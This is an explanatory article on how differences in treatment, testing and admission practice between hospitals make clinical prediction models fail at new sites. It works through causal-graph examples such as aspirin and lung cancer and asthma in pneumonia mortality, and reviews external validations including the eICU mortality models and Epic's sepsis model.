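# How differences in treatment practice between hospitals break medical prediction models, and what stability methods can do

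## What changes when a prediction model moves to another hospital?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes what a hospital has recorded about a patient and returns a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, such as pneumonia, while prognostic models estimate the probability of a future event, such as death or readmission within a month. The inputs, called features, can be almost anything in the record, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results, prescriptions, free-text notes and the pixels of a scan. The quantity to predict is called the target. Some of these models are in clinical use, including QRISK, for cardiovascular disease, and PREDICT, for survival after breast cancer.

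Developers fit ("train") a model on past patients whose outcomes they already know. Doctors then use it on new patients, often in a different hospital, where it frequently does worse. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe this as the common experience of people who build models from electronic health records. They use *site* to mean a location in time as well as in space, so the same hospital at a later date counts as a new site.

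One reason for the drop is that a hospital record reflects both the patient's disease and staff decisions about which tests to order, which drugs to start and which ward to put the patient on. The entries these decisions leave in the record help prediction, but the same entries mean something different at a hospital where staff decide differently.

### Scoring a model, and what a random split misses

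Discrimination is a model's ability to tell patients with the outcome from patients without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the C-statistic). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

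Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In an example from *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022), a model gives a group of patients an average risk of 40%, so 40% of them should turn out to have the outcome. A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every risk doesn't change it, but a model that was calibrated would then predict half the observed rate. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average rate has an AUROC of 0.5, yet it is calibrated in the weak sense that its average prediction matches the observed rate.

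Developers normally test a new model by splitting their records at random, fitting the model on one part (say four fifths) and scoring it on the rest. This is a good check for overfitting, where a model depends partly on patterns that are in the training records only by chance, because those patterns will not recur in the held-back records. It doesn't show how the model will perform at another hospital, because both parts share the same doctors, machines, prescribing habits and anything else peculiar to the original hospital.

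The training and test data are both samples from one joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the features and Y is the target, so the test score estimates performance under P. The new hospital has some other distribution Q(X, Y), and any difference between P and Q is a *distribution shift*. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, Sontag calls doing well on Q with data from P alone "An Impossible Problem", because the task is not well posed without assumptions or information about Q. Information about Q can come from *external validation*, testing the finished model on data from a site that took no part in training. Assumptions have to come from thinking about what could plausibly differ between the hospitals.

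Some failures at new hospitals come from technical errors. Lasko and colleagues list undetected overfitting and information leaks, such as training records that include antibiotics started after doctors had already recognised the infection. They also list mismatched labels, as when two hospitals file equivalent blood tests under different standard codes. They argue that real differences between sites drive many failures, but they know of no experiment that measures how much these differences and the errors each contribute.

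### One distribution, several mechanisms

To say what differs between two hospitals, it helps to draw a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Sontag uses a small one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Demographics (D) influence who gets sepsis (S). Both influence the vital signs (V), and both influence whether a doctor orders a laboratory test (O). The laboratory result on file (L) depends on the order and on sepsis. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

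P(D, S, V, O, L) = P(D) × P(S | D) × P(V | D, S) × P(O | D, S) × P(L | O, S)

Splitting the distribution along causal lines is useful because each factor, or *mechanism*, corresponds to a separate process in the world, so one can change while the others stay the same. Biology mostly determines P(V | D, S). Clinicians determine P(O | D, S), which is part of the hospital's *treatment policy* (the term here covers tests and ward assignments as well as drugs). If two hospitals differ only in their ordering habits, only one of the five factors differs between them.

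A sepsis model, however, does not estimate these factors one by one. It estimates P(S | D, V, O, L), the probability of sepsis given everything on file, and by Bayes' rule that is proportional to

P(S | D) × P(V | D, S) × P(O | D, S) × P(L | O, S)

P(D) cancels because it is the same whether or not the patient has sepsis, but P(O | D, S) remains. The correct prediction therefore depends on the doctors' ordering habits, even though the goal was only to predict sepsis.

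### Patient mix, disease frequency and practice

A change in the patient mix alone is a *covariate shift*: P(X) changes, but P(Y | X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. If age raises risk in the same way everywhere, a 70-year-old has the same risk at both hospitals, and the second hospital just has more 70-year-olds. Sontag notes that, with unlimited data, a flexible enough model would then predict as well as any model could at the new hospital, provided that every kind of patient there had some chance of appearing in the training data. But real data are finite, and a straight line fitted to younger patients may give inaccurate predictions for older ones.

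Hospitals may also differ in something nobody recorded, such as an occupational exposure that influences both a feature and the target. Butler and colleagues point out that a change in the frequency of such a factor alters P(Y | X) as well, even though every causal mechanism stays the same. A difference in patient mix alone is therefore reassuring only if the record contains whatever is different about the patients.

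In a *label shift*, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it, so P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A patient with the symptom has a 47% chance of having the disease at a hospital where 10% of patients have it, and a 77% chance at one where 30% do. A model from the first hospital will be badly calibrated at the second, but what it learned about the symptom is still right. Bayes' rule can correct its predictions using only one new number, the local frequency of the disease.

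These two shifts affect different scores. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), when a model predicts from causes, as many prognosis models do, a change in patient mix changes the AUROC but leaves calibration intact. When a model predicts from effects, as many diagnosis models do, a change in disease frequency changes calibration but leaves the AUROC intact. For example, if all the patients at the new hospital are in their eighties, age no longer helps to rank them, even though each predicted risk is correct. The AUROC compares a random sick patient with a random healthy one, so the proportion of sick patients doesn't affect it. A lower AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that the new hospital practises medicine differently.

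The third kind of change, in a mechanism such as P(treatment | condition), can alter what a feature means. In Butler and colleagues' example, a model predicts severe dementia within two years, and one of its features is a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. One clinic prescribes it only once symptoms are advanced, while another prescribes it at the first signs. In their graph, unrecorded brain degeneration causes both the prescription and the later dementia, and the drug has no effect on the outcome.

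A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that at each of two clinics, 20% of patients have advanced degeneration, and that 80% of those patients but only 10% of the others have severe dementia two years later. The first clinic prescribes donepezil to 90% of the advanced patients and 10% of the rest, and 58% of its patients on the drug develop severe dementia. The second clinic prescribes it to 90% and 70% of the same groups, and 27% of its patients on the drug develop severe dementia. A model from the first clinic would give the second clinic's donepezil patients about twice their real risk, even though the disease and the patients are the same at both. Correcting for age or for the frequency of dementia would not fix this.

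Machine-learning papers often classify the donepezil case as "concept shift", meaning any change in P(Y | X). Butler and colleagues object that this label doesn't identify the cause. A new prescribing policy, an unrecorded common cause and a different admission rule can all produce the same statistical pattern yet require different remedies. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there differs. Analysts try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it barely helps, whereas recalibrating the measurements would have helped. They add that in healthcare, several kinds of shift occurring together are more common than any one kind alone.

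### Confounders, colliders and open paths

Later arguments about which features are safe to use depend on how associations arise in a causal graph. Graphs with three variables are enough to show this. "Conditioning" on a variable here means looking only at patients who share a value of it or, roughly equivalently, giving it to the model as an input.

In a chain such as smoking → lung cancer → weight loss, the two ends are associated, but conditioning on the middle variable removes the association. In this simplified graph, smoking does not help predict weight loss among patients who all have lung cancer.

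In the fork donepezil ← degeneration → severe dementia, degeneration is a *confounder*, a common cause of the other two variables. Conditioning on it would again remove the association between them. But degeneration isn't in the medical record, so the association remains. Researchers call a feature like donepezil a confounded feature.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it can create an association between them even if they are independent. Butler and colleagues give the example asthma → admission ← heart failure. Suppose one person in ten has severe asthma and one in ten has heart failure, independently of each other, and a strict hospital admits only people with at least one of the two. One in ten of its asthma patients has heart failure, but all of its other patients do. In this hospital's data, asthma would therefore appear to protect against heart failure,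 and the apparent protection would shrink at a hospital with a more generous admission rule. This happens even if admission is not a variable in the model, because the database holds only admitted patients and so is already conditioned on admission.

In larger graphs, a path is any route along the arrows, in either direction. A path is *open*, meaning that it transmits association, if we have conditioned on every collider along it (or on some effect of that collider) and not on the middle variable of any chain or fork. Two variables with no open path between them are independent, and are called d-separated. All of a feature's predictive power comes through open paths to the target. If one of those paths depends on a mechanism that varies between hospitals, the predictive power also depends on that mechanism. Researchers mark such mechanisms with an extra node and call the resulting graph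 a selection diagram.

A *spurious correlation* can then be defined as an association that helps prediction in the training data but depends on an unstable mechanism, meaning one that differs between sites, or on which patients were included in the data. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on which sites are considered. Among clinics that all prescribe donepezil late, the link between the drug and approaching dementia is reliable, but it becomes spurious if the set also includes a clinic that prescribes early.

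A spurious association can be statistically real at the training hospital. Unlike an overfitted pattern, it would appear again in a fresh sample from that hospital, and more data from there would only estimate it more exactly. In the data behind a well-known 1997 model, for example, pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often because they tended to go straight to intensive care. Lasko and colleagues object to calling the use of such patterns cheating. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered a film and why, which is information about the hospital's process as much as about the patient.

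### The problem in early computer diagnosis

The problem of moving a model between hospitals is about as old as computer diagnosis. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, applied Bayes' rule to congenital heart disease at a laboratory in Salt Lake City. They tabulated the frequency of each of 33 conditions among their referrals and the probability of each of 50 findings in each condition, using published data, 1,035 of their own patients and, for rare defects, estimates from physiology. In 36 cases the program's first choice matched the final diagnosis at least as often as the first choices of three experienced cardiologists. They expected disease frequencies and ages to vary between populations, but wrote that the probability of each symptom in each disease "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next", which is now called the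 label-shift assumption.

Lasko and colleagues say that Warner's model for diagnosing congenital heart disease failed on outside data. They also say that Bruce and Yarnall met similar failures in 1966 with data from three sites, and blamed differences in the conditional probabilities. Warner's own group gave a milder account. In *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1968), Veasy, Warner and Toronto report that Bruce found the approach workable but saw some different probabilities in a small series of his own patients. Even so, they now warned that their figures "could be quite different for another laboratory". At their own laboratory, the share of referrals with an atrial septal defect (a hole between the upper chambers of the heart) had gone from 8.1% in the first table to 16.0% after a review of 637 cases.

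Tim de Dombal, who worked in the department of surgery at Leeds, reported with Leaper and colleagues in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972) that their system was right in 91.8% of 304 patients. Nine years later, de Dombal, Staniland and Clamp (1981), in *Geographical variation in disease presentation*, drew on international surveys of 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain, 1,500 with inflammatory bowel disease and 1,300 with bleeding in the upper gut. Both the frequency of the diseases and the probability of symptoms within each disease varied from place to place. They thought this variation was large enough to threaten the widespread use of any automated decision system. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayes'-rule program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. Its accuracy was between 48 and 59%, compared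 with 65% for the clinicians.

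## How does a different treatment policy make a model wrong?

Warner's heart-disease program relied on each symptom being equally common among patients with a given disease at every hospital. That assumption can fail even when two hospitals have identical patients with the same diseases, because treatment changes symptoms and the hospitals may treat patients differently. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses a small lung cancer example to show how this makes a model wrong.

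### Aspirin, smoking and chest pain

The model has to estimate the probability that a patient has lung cancer (T) from two features, chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and because of the heart disease doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Smoking isn't in the record. The joint distribution splits into

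P(K) × P(T | K) × P(A | K) × P(C | T, A)

and only P(A | K), the policy for prescribing aspirin, differs between hospitals.

In this made-up example, half of all patients smoke, and 20% of smokers but only 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, while hospital 2 does the reverse. Chest pain affects 80% of cancer patients who don't take aspirin and 40% of those who do. Among people without cancer, the figures are 20% and 5%.

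The overall risk of cancer is 11% at both hospitals, halfway between 20% and 2%. At hospital 1, 80% of the patients on aspirin are smokers, so the risk among patients on aspirin is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. At hospital 2, only 20% of the patients on aspirin are smokers, so their risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Like donepezil in the dementia example, aspirin is only a marker for an unrecorded cause. Because the hospitals' policies differ, it indicates above-average risk at hospital 1 and below-average risk at hospital 2.

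Suppose a patient on aspirin also has chest pain. Of every 1,000 aspirin takers at hospital 1, 164 have cancer, and 40% of those (65.6) have pain. The other 836 don't have cancer, and 5% of those (41.8) have pain. The patient's risk of cancer is therefore 65.6 / 107.4, or 61%. The same calculation for hospital 2 gives 22.4 / 69.6, or 32%. The table shows the correct risk for every combination.

| Patient | Risk at hospital 1 | Risk at hospital 2 |
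|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and pain | 61% | 32% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 19% | 44% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 11% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 1.5% | 4.7% |

A model that is perfect at hospital 1 gives hospital 2's patients the risks in hospital 1's column. The more worrying error is probably in the second row, where the model predicts a 19% risk for patients whose real risk is 44%. About 15% of hospital 2's patients are in that group.

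The usual summary scores would not reveal these errors. The model's AUROC is 0.78 at both hospitals because patients with pain still rank above patients without it. Its average prediction at hospital 2 is 10.6%, close to the true 11%, because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. Detecting the errors requires comparing predicted and observed risk within each group.

The size of the errors depends on how much practice differs, and a complete reversal is an extreme case. If hospital 2 instead gave aspirin to 60% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers, the risk for a patient with pain who was given aspirin would be 54%, not far from hospital 1's 61%.

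### Why dropping aspirin is not enough

If the record included smoking, the problem would disappear. The correct prediction would be proportional to P(T | K) × P(C | T, A). The prescribing policy cancels because, once we know whether a patient smokes, the chance of being on aspirin is the same with or without cancer. At both hospitals, a smoker on aspirin with chest pain has a 67% risk, and a non-smoker with the same features has a 14% risk. The 61% and 32% in the table are averages of these two risks, weighted by the share of patients in each group who smoke.

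Without smoking in the record, the model has to average over smokers and non-smokers:

P(T | A, C) ∝ P(C | T, A) × Σ_K P(K) × P(T | K) × P(A | K)

The policy is now inside the sum, where it can't cancel.

Deleting aspirin from the model and predicting from chest pain alone shrinks the gap between the hospitals but doesn't remove it. The risk for a patient with pain is then 32% at hospital 1 and 42% at hospital 2, so the gap now runs in the other direction. Most cancer patients are smokers, so 75% of cancer patients at hospital 1 take aspirin, which often masks their pain, compared with 25% at hospital 2. Chest pain therefore appears in 50% of cancer patients at hospital 1 and 70% at hospital 2, which means Warner's constant differs between the hospitals although the biology is the same.

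The causal graph shows why neither leaving aspirin out of the model nor including it works. Leaving it out keeps the path C ← A ← K → T open, and that path runs through the prescribing policy. Including it blocks the path, but aspirin use is also a collider, because both smoking and the hospital's policy affect it. Conditioning on it therefore makes the link between aspirin and smoking, and hence cancer, depend on the policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the only stable set of features here is the empty one. A model with no features gives every patient a risk of 11%, which is correct on average at both hospitals but useless for diagnosis.

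*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) had earlier described the same structure with different variables. A hospital screens for meningitis, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Smokers have a higher risk of meningitis and are also more likely to take beta blockers, which lower blood pressure too. If beta blockers are removed from the model, blood pressure still reflects their effect, so it has to be removed as well, and the model loses the direct medical evidence of meningitis. Both papers describe ways to recover some of that evidence, either by deleting the prescribing mechanism from the distribution or by estimating what the blood pressure would have been without the drug.

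### Treatment that makes sick patients look safe

Aspirin doesn't affect lung cancer in the example above. When a treatment does prevent the outcome the model predicts, high-risk patients who receive it can look low-risk in the data. The best-known case comes from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh, which in the 1990s tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home.

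*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on data from 14,199 adult inpatients treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The models used up to 46 findings from around the time of admission to predict death in hospital. About 11% of patients died. The methods had similar error rates, and among the roughly 30% of patients each ranked most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

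One of the methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the method and gives a few sample rules, such as one that puts patients with very low blood pressure at high risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the rule that became famous. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

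The pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, the intensive care that these patients usually received was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients overall. But a doctor who used the pattern to decide whom to send home would deny these patients the care that had produced it.

A hospital's treatment policy can determine whether asthma appears to raise or lower a pneumonia patient's risk of death. As a made-up example, suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while those with asthma have a 20% risk of death on an ordinary ward and a 5% risk in intensive care. If one hospital sends 90% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care, 6.5% of all its asthmatic patients die, and asthma appears protective. If another hospital sends only 20%, the death rate among its asthmatic patients is 17%, and asthma appears dangerous.

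Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team decided they were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct this by changing the weight. They could have repaired the neural network too, for example by removing asthma and retraining, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody had thought to look for. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

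That worry seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every curve. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

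The intensive care explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for it, and the 46 features don't include where in the hospital a patient went. In a later talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. That is patient behavior rather than hospital policy, but it could also differ from place to place.

### A shifted policy or the wrong question?

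Researchers disagree about what kind of mistake this was. Subbaswamy and Saria cite the asthma paper as an example of the dangerous predictions a model can make when its training and deployment data have different distributions. On that view, the unstable mechanism is the policy of sending asthmatics to hospital and on to intensive care, which held in the training data but would stop holding once doctors used the model to decide admissions.

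Lasko and colleagues think this misses the core problem, which is that the researchers trained the model to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home.

The original researchers knew about this gap. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino and colleagues warn that a model trained only on inpatients has learned to predict inpatient mortality. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have provided the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill patients home.

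For the use the Pittsburgh team had in mind, the better diagnosis seems to be that the model was built for the wrong question. If every hospital treated asthmatics the same way, the model would predict inpatient deaths correctly everywhere, and external validation on inpatients would find nothing wrong. The model would still be dangerous as a guide to sending asthmatics home, and no method for removing unstable associations could fix it, because the data contain nobody who was treated at home. Caruana (2022) takes a similar position in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calling the model good for health insurance but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

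Even when risk under usual inpatient care is the right thing to predict, a model can fail at a new hospital, because "usual care" is a local policy. In the made-up example, an asthmatic's risk under usual care is 6.5% at one hospital and 17% at the other. An insurer who moved a model from the first hospital to the second would underestimate this risk, even though the model was trained to predict what the insurer wants to know. A model for treatment decisions needs to predict risk under a stated treatment, while a model for insurers needs to allow for differences in usual care.

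Lasko and colleagues also criticise the manual repair because it changes individual weights without addressing the violated assumption. A weight of zero gives an asthmatic the same risk as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous at home. A positive weight would be better, but analysts can't estimate its size from the inpatient data. If they dropped asthma and retrained the model, wheezing, another of the 46 features, could partly replace it, as chest pain did for aspirin.

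Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, returned to the problem with 2,287 patients from five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, this time including people treated at home. They also broadened the target from death to include severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthmatic whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would now count as having had a bad outcome.

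This deals with part of the asthma problem, but it also makes the target depend on the admission policy. Of the 79 dire outcomes among the test patients, 27 were intensive-care admissions alone. A hospital that admits patients to intensive care more readily could therefore record more dire outcomes among equally sick people.

The best model, a neural network, recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. But the paper's figures imply that 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, including three of the five with dire outcomes. The comparison assumes that these 132 people would have done as well at home.

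Cooper and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that the model is used to send only very low-risk patients home. They also cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors with access to a mortality model used fewer hospital resources without harming patients' wellbeing. The trial is good evidence about the average patient, but its size means it could easily miss harm to a small group such as asthmatics.

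The investigators also could have tested the effect of local practice but didn't. They had chosen Pittsburgh and Boston because earlier work suggested that the two cities managed patients differently, but they pooled all the patients and split them at random for the models. The network's AUROC of 0.863 therefore doesn't show whether a model from one city would work in the other.

### Test orders and missing values

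Doctors often order a test because they suspect a problem, and the timing of the order can also reflect suspicion. Hospitals routinely take blood early in the morning to have results ready for the ward round, so a sample taken at another hour may mean that someone was worried. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), the time of day when doctors order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The review also describes a 24-hour pattern in the blood glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the pattern came at least partly from sampling sicker patients more often.

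A missing test is informative too. In the pneumonia data, a zero could mean that a value was normal or that nobody had recorded it. Caruana and colleagues found that their model lowered the predicted risk of patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that recorded every normal heart rate would give the model values that were absent from its training data.

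*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a simulated example in which half of the patients are ill, and doctors test 73% of the ill patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The model uses the test result when there is one. For an untested patient, it predicts a 27% risk of illness, which is the proportion of untested patients who are ill. If doctors start testing only 27% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones, that proportion rises to 43%, but the model still predicts 27%.

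In this simulation, the model performs better with slightly more testing and worse with much more. Reducing testing generally does more harm than increasing it, probably because a reduction both changes what a missing test means and leaves the model with fewer results.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) studied the same problem with real patients in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. They trained a sepsis model on data from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital and applied it at another in the same network. The two had similar patients and rates of sepsis, but the first ordered laboratory tests for 11% of patients and the second for 23%. The model was slightly less accurate at the second hospital. Their analysis suggested that the model would do worst at hospitals that test widely, where a test order is weaker evidence that a doctor suspected sepsis.

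The small drop in accuracy is somewhat reassuring, but accuracy is an insensitive measure here. Only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be right 97.9% of the time. A change that mattered a great deal to patients with sepsis might barely affect accuracy.

Recording smoking would have solved the aspirin problem, because the prescribing policy depended only on smoking. Test orders are harder to deal with in this respect, because a doctor orders a test in response to signs of the target disease itself, possibly including the patient's appearance or a relative's account of the past few days. The ordering policy would cancel only if the record contained everything that made the doctor suspect the disease.

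Filling in missing values doesn't solve this either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) used a separate model to estimate missing laboratory values before making predictions, but reports that the prediction model still had access to some information about the testing pattern. Lasko and colleagues add that using testing decisions as features can create feedback loops. For example, if a high predicted risk prompts doctors to order more tests, those orders may raise the next prediction even though the patient is no sicker.

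### Who gets into the data

Selection can also create unstable associations, as it did for asthma and heart failure at the hospital with the strict admission rule. In a second version of Subbaswamy and Saria's meningitis example, a local clinic looks after people with chronic conditions, so people who take beta blockers and don't have meningitis rarely come to the hospital. The hospital's data therefore contain too few of them.

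Suppose that 1,000 people might come to the hospital, that 100 of them have meningitis, and that 30% of people take beta blockers whether or not they have it. (These numbers are also made up, and they leave smoking aside.) Of the 300 people on beta blockers, 30 have meningitis, so their risk is 10%, the same as everyone else's. If the clinic keeps 180 of the 270 without meningitis away from the hospital, the hospital's data contain 30 people with meningitis among 120 on beta blockers, a risk of 25%. The risk for everyone else is still 10%. A model trained on these data would predict a higher risk of meningitis for people on beta blockers, which would be wrong at a hospital with no such clinic nearby.

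Selection may also have contributed to the asthma result. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but sent home equally ill patients without asthma, the asthmatics in the inpatient data would have been less ill on average than the other inpatients. Vital signs and laboratory results would account for some of that difference, but probably not all of it. The published data aren't enough to determine how much of the apparent protection came from selection and how much from intensive care.

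Researchers can introduce selection when they require each patient to have enough data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with severe, life-threatening illness (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A rule that keeps only well-documented patients therefore tends to keep the sick ones. How sick they are depends partly on how readily the hospital tests and prescribes, so the same rule can select different kinds of patients at two hospitals.

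Recording more features doesn't necessarily help with selection. Smoking was missing from the aspirin data, but a hospital could start recording it. People who went to the clinic or stayed at home have no rows in the hospital's data, so finding out about them requires data from somewhere else.

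## How much accuracy do models lose at new hospitals, and is practice to blame?

External validation measures how much worse a model does at a new hospital, but it rarely identifies the cause. Some models do almost as well as they did where they were developed, while others lose half of their performance. The cause may be a different treatment policy, but it may also be a small training set or differences in disease definition, equipment or patients.

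### Mortality models in intensive care

One of the largest tests used the eICU database, which holds records from American hospitals in a single remote-monitoring programme for intensive care. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) analysed 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They used logistic regression to predict death in hospital from age, whether the patient was admitted for planned surgery, and 12 measurements such as blood pressure and urine output. They used the worst value of each measurement from the first 24 hours.

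They then trained a model at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the other nine. The median AUROC at a new hospital was 0.801, and the median loss was 0.018. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032, so AUROC rose in at least a quarter of the tests.

Some of that spread is probably noise. To keep the comparison fair, Singh and colleagues used only 1,631 stays from each hospital and held back a tenth of these to test the model at its own hospital. At typical death rates for these hospitals (about 4 to 9%), that tenth contains only 6 to 15 deaths, which is too few to estimate an AUROC precisely.

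Calibration was also poor, with a median calibration slope of 0.853 at new hospitals. A slope below the ideal value of 1 means that the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. Singh and colleagues note that a slope like this usually indicates overfitting, which is plausible for models trained on roughly 60 to 140 deaths each.

Models trained at the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087, much more than models from the other hospitals. That hospital had an unusually low death rate, so its 1,631 stays included fewer deaths to learn from, and its patients probably also differed from those elsewhere.

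When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median loss almost disappeared (0.001) and the median slope rose to 0.968. They credit the pooling, but each regional model was also trained on about three times as many patients, so the improvement may come from more varied data, more data, or both. Pooling also averages out differences between hospitals in the test data, so a model that does well on a whole region could still do badly at one hospital in it.

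Pooling also didn't remove a racial gap in missed deaths, which the AUROC doesn't measure. In tests between individual hospitals, the share of deaths that a model missed typically differed by 9 percentage points between two broad racial groups. In tests between regions, the gap was still 4 points.

Singh and colleagues also looked for causes, using an algorithm that infers a causal graph from patterns of association. In the graph, the hospital directly affected age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory results. Treatments were not among the features, but they could still have had an effect. In the graph, the hospital directly affected urine output, for example, which depends on both the patient's kidneys and the fluids and diuretics that doctors give. The database doesn't record enough about each hospital to separate these explanations, and Singh and colleagues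 leave open whether care practices caused the losses.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63 when they tested the model on close to 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

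The gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's is large, but some of it would probably have appeared even at the hospitals where Epic developed the model, because the Michigan team also measured accuracy differently. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and they left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

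Leaving out late alerts matters because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Like a test order, an antibiotic order often reflects a doctor's suspicion, and a model that scores well by repeating that suspicion is of little use as a warning. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotics among the possible reasons for the model's poor results, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the accuracy loss it caused.

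*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations at other hospitals with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled 22 validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for Epic's readmission model and 0.79 for its general deterioration model.

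#### How much depends on the definition

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how the definition of sepsis alone affects a model's measured accuracy. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024, without showing clinicians the predictions. They scored the same predictions against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (the definition researchers use most often), and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition.

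The hospitals, patients and model were the same each time, so the range of 0.09 comes entirely from the label definition. It is about five times the median loss between hospitals in the eICU study. When a validation changes both the hospital and the label definition, it is therefore easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

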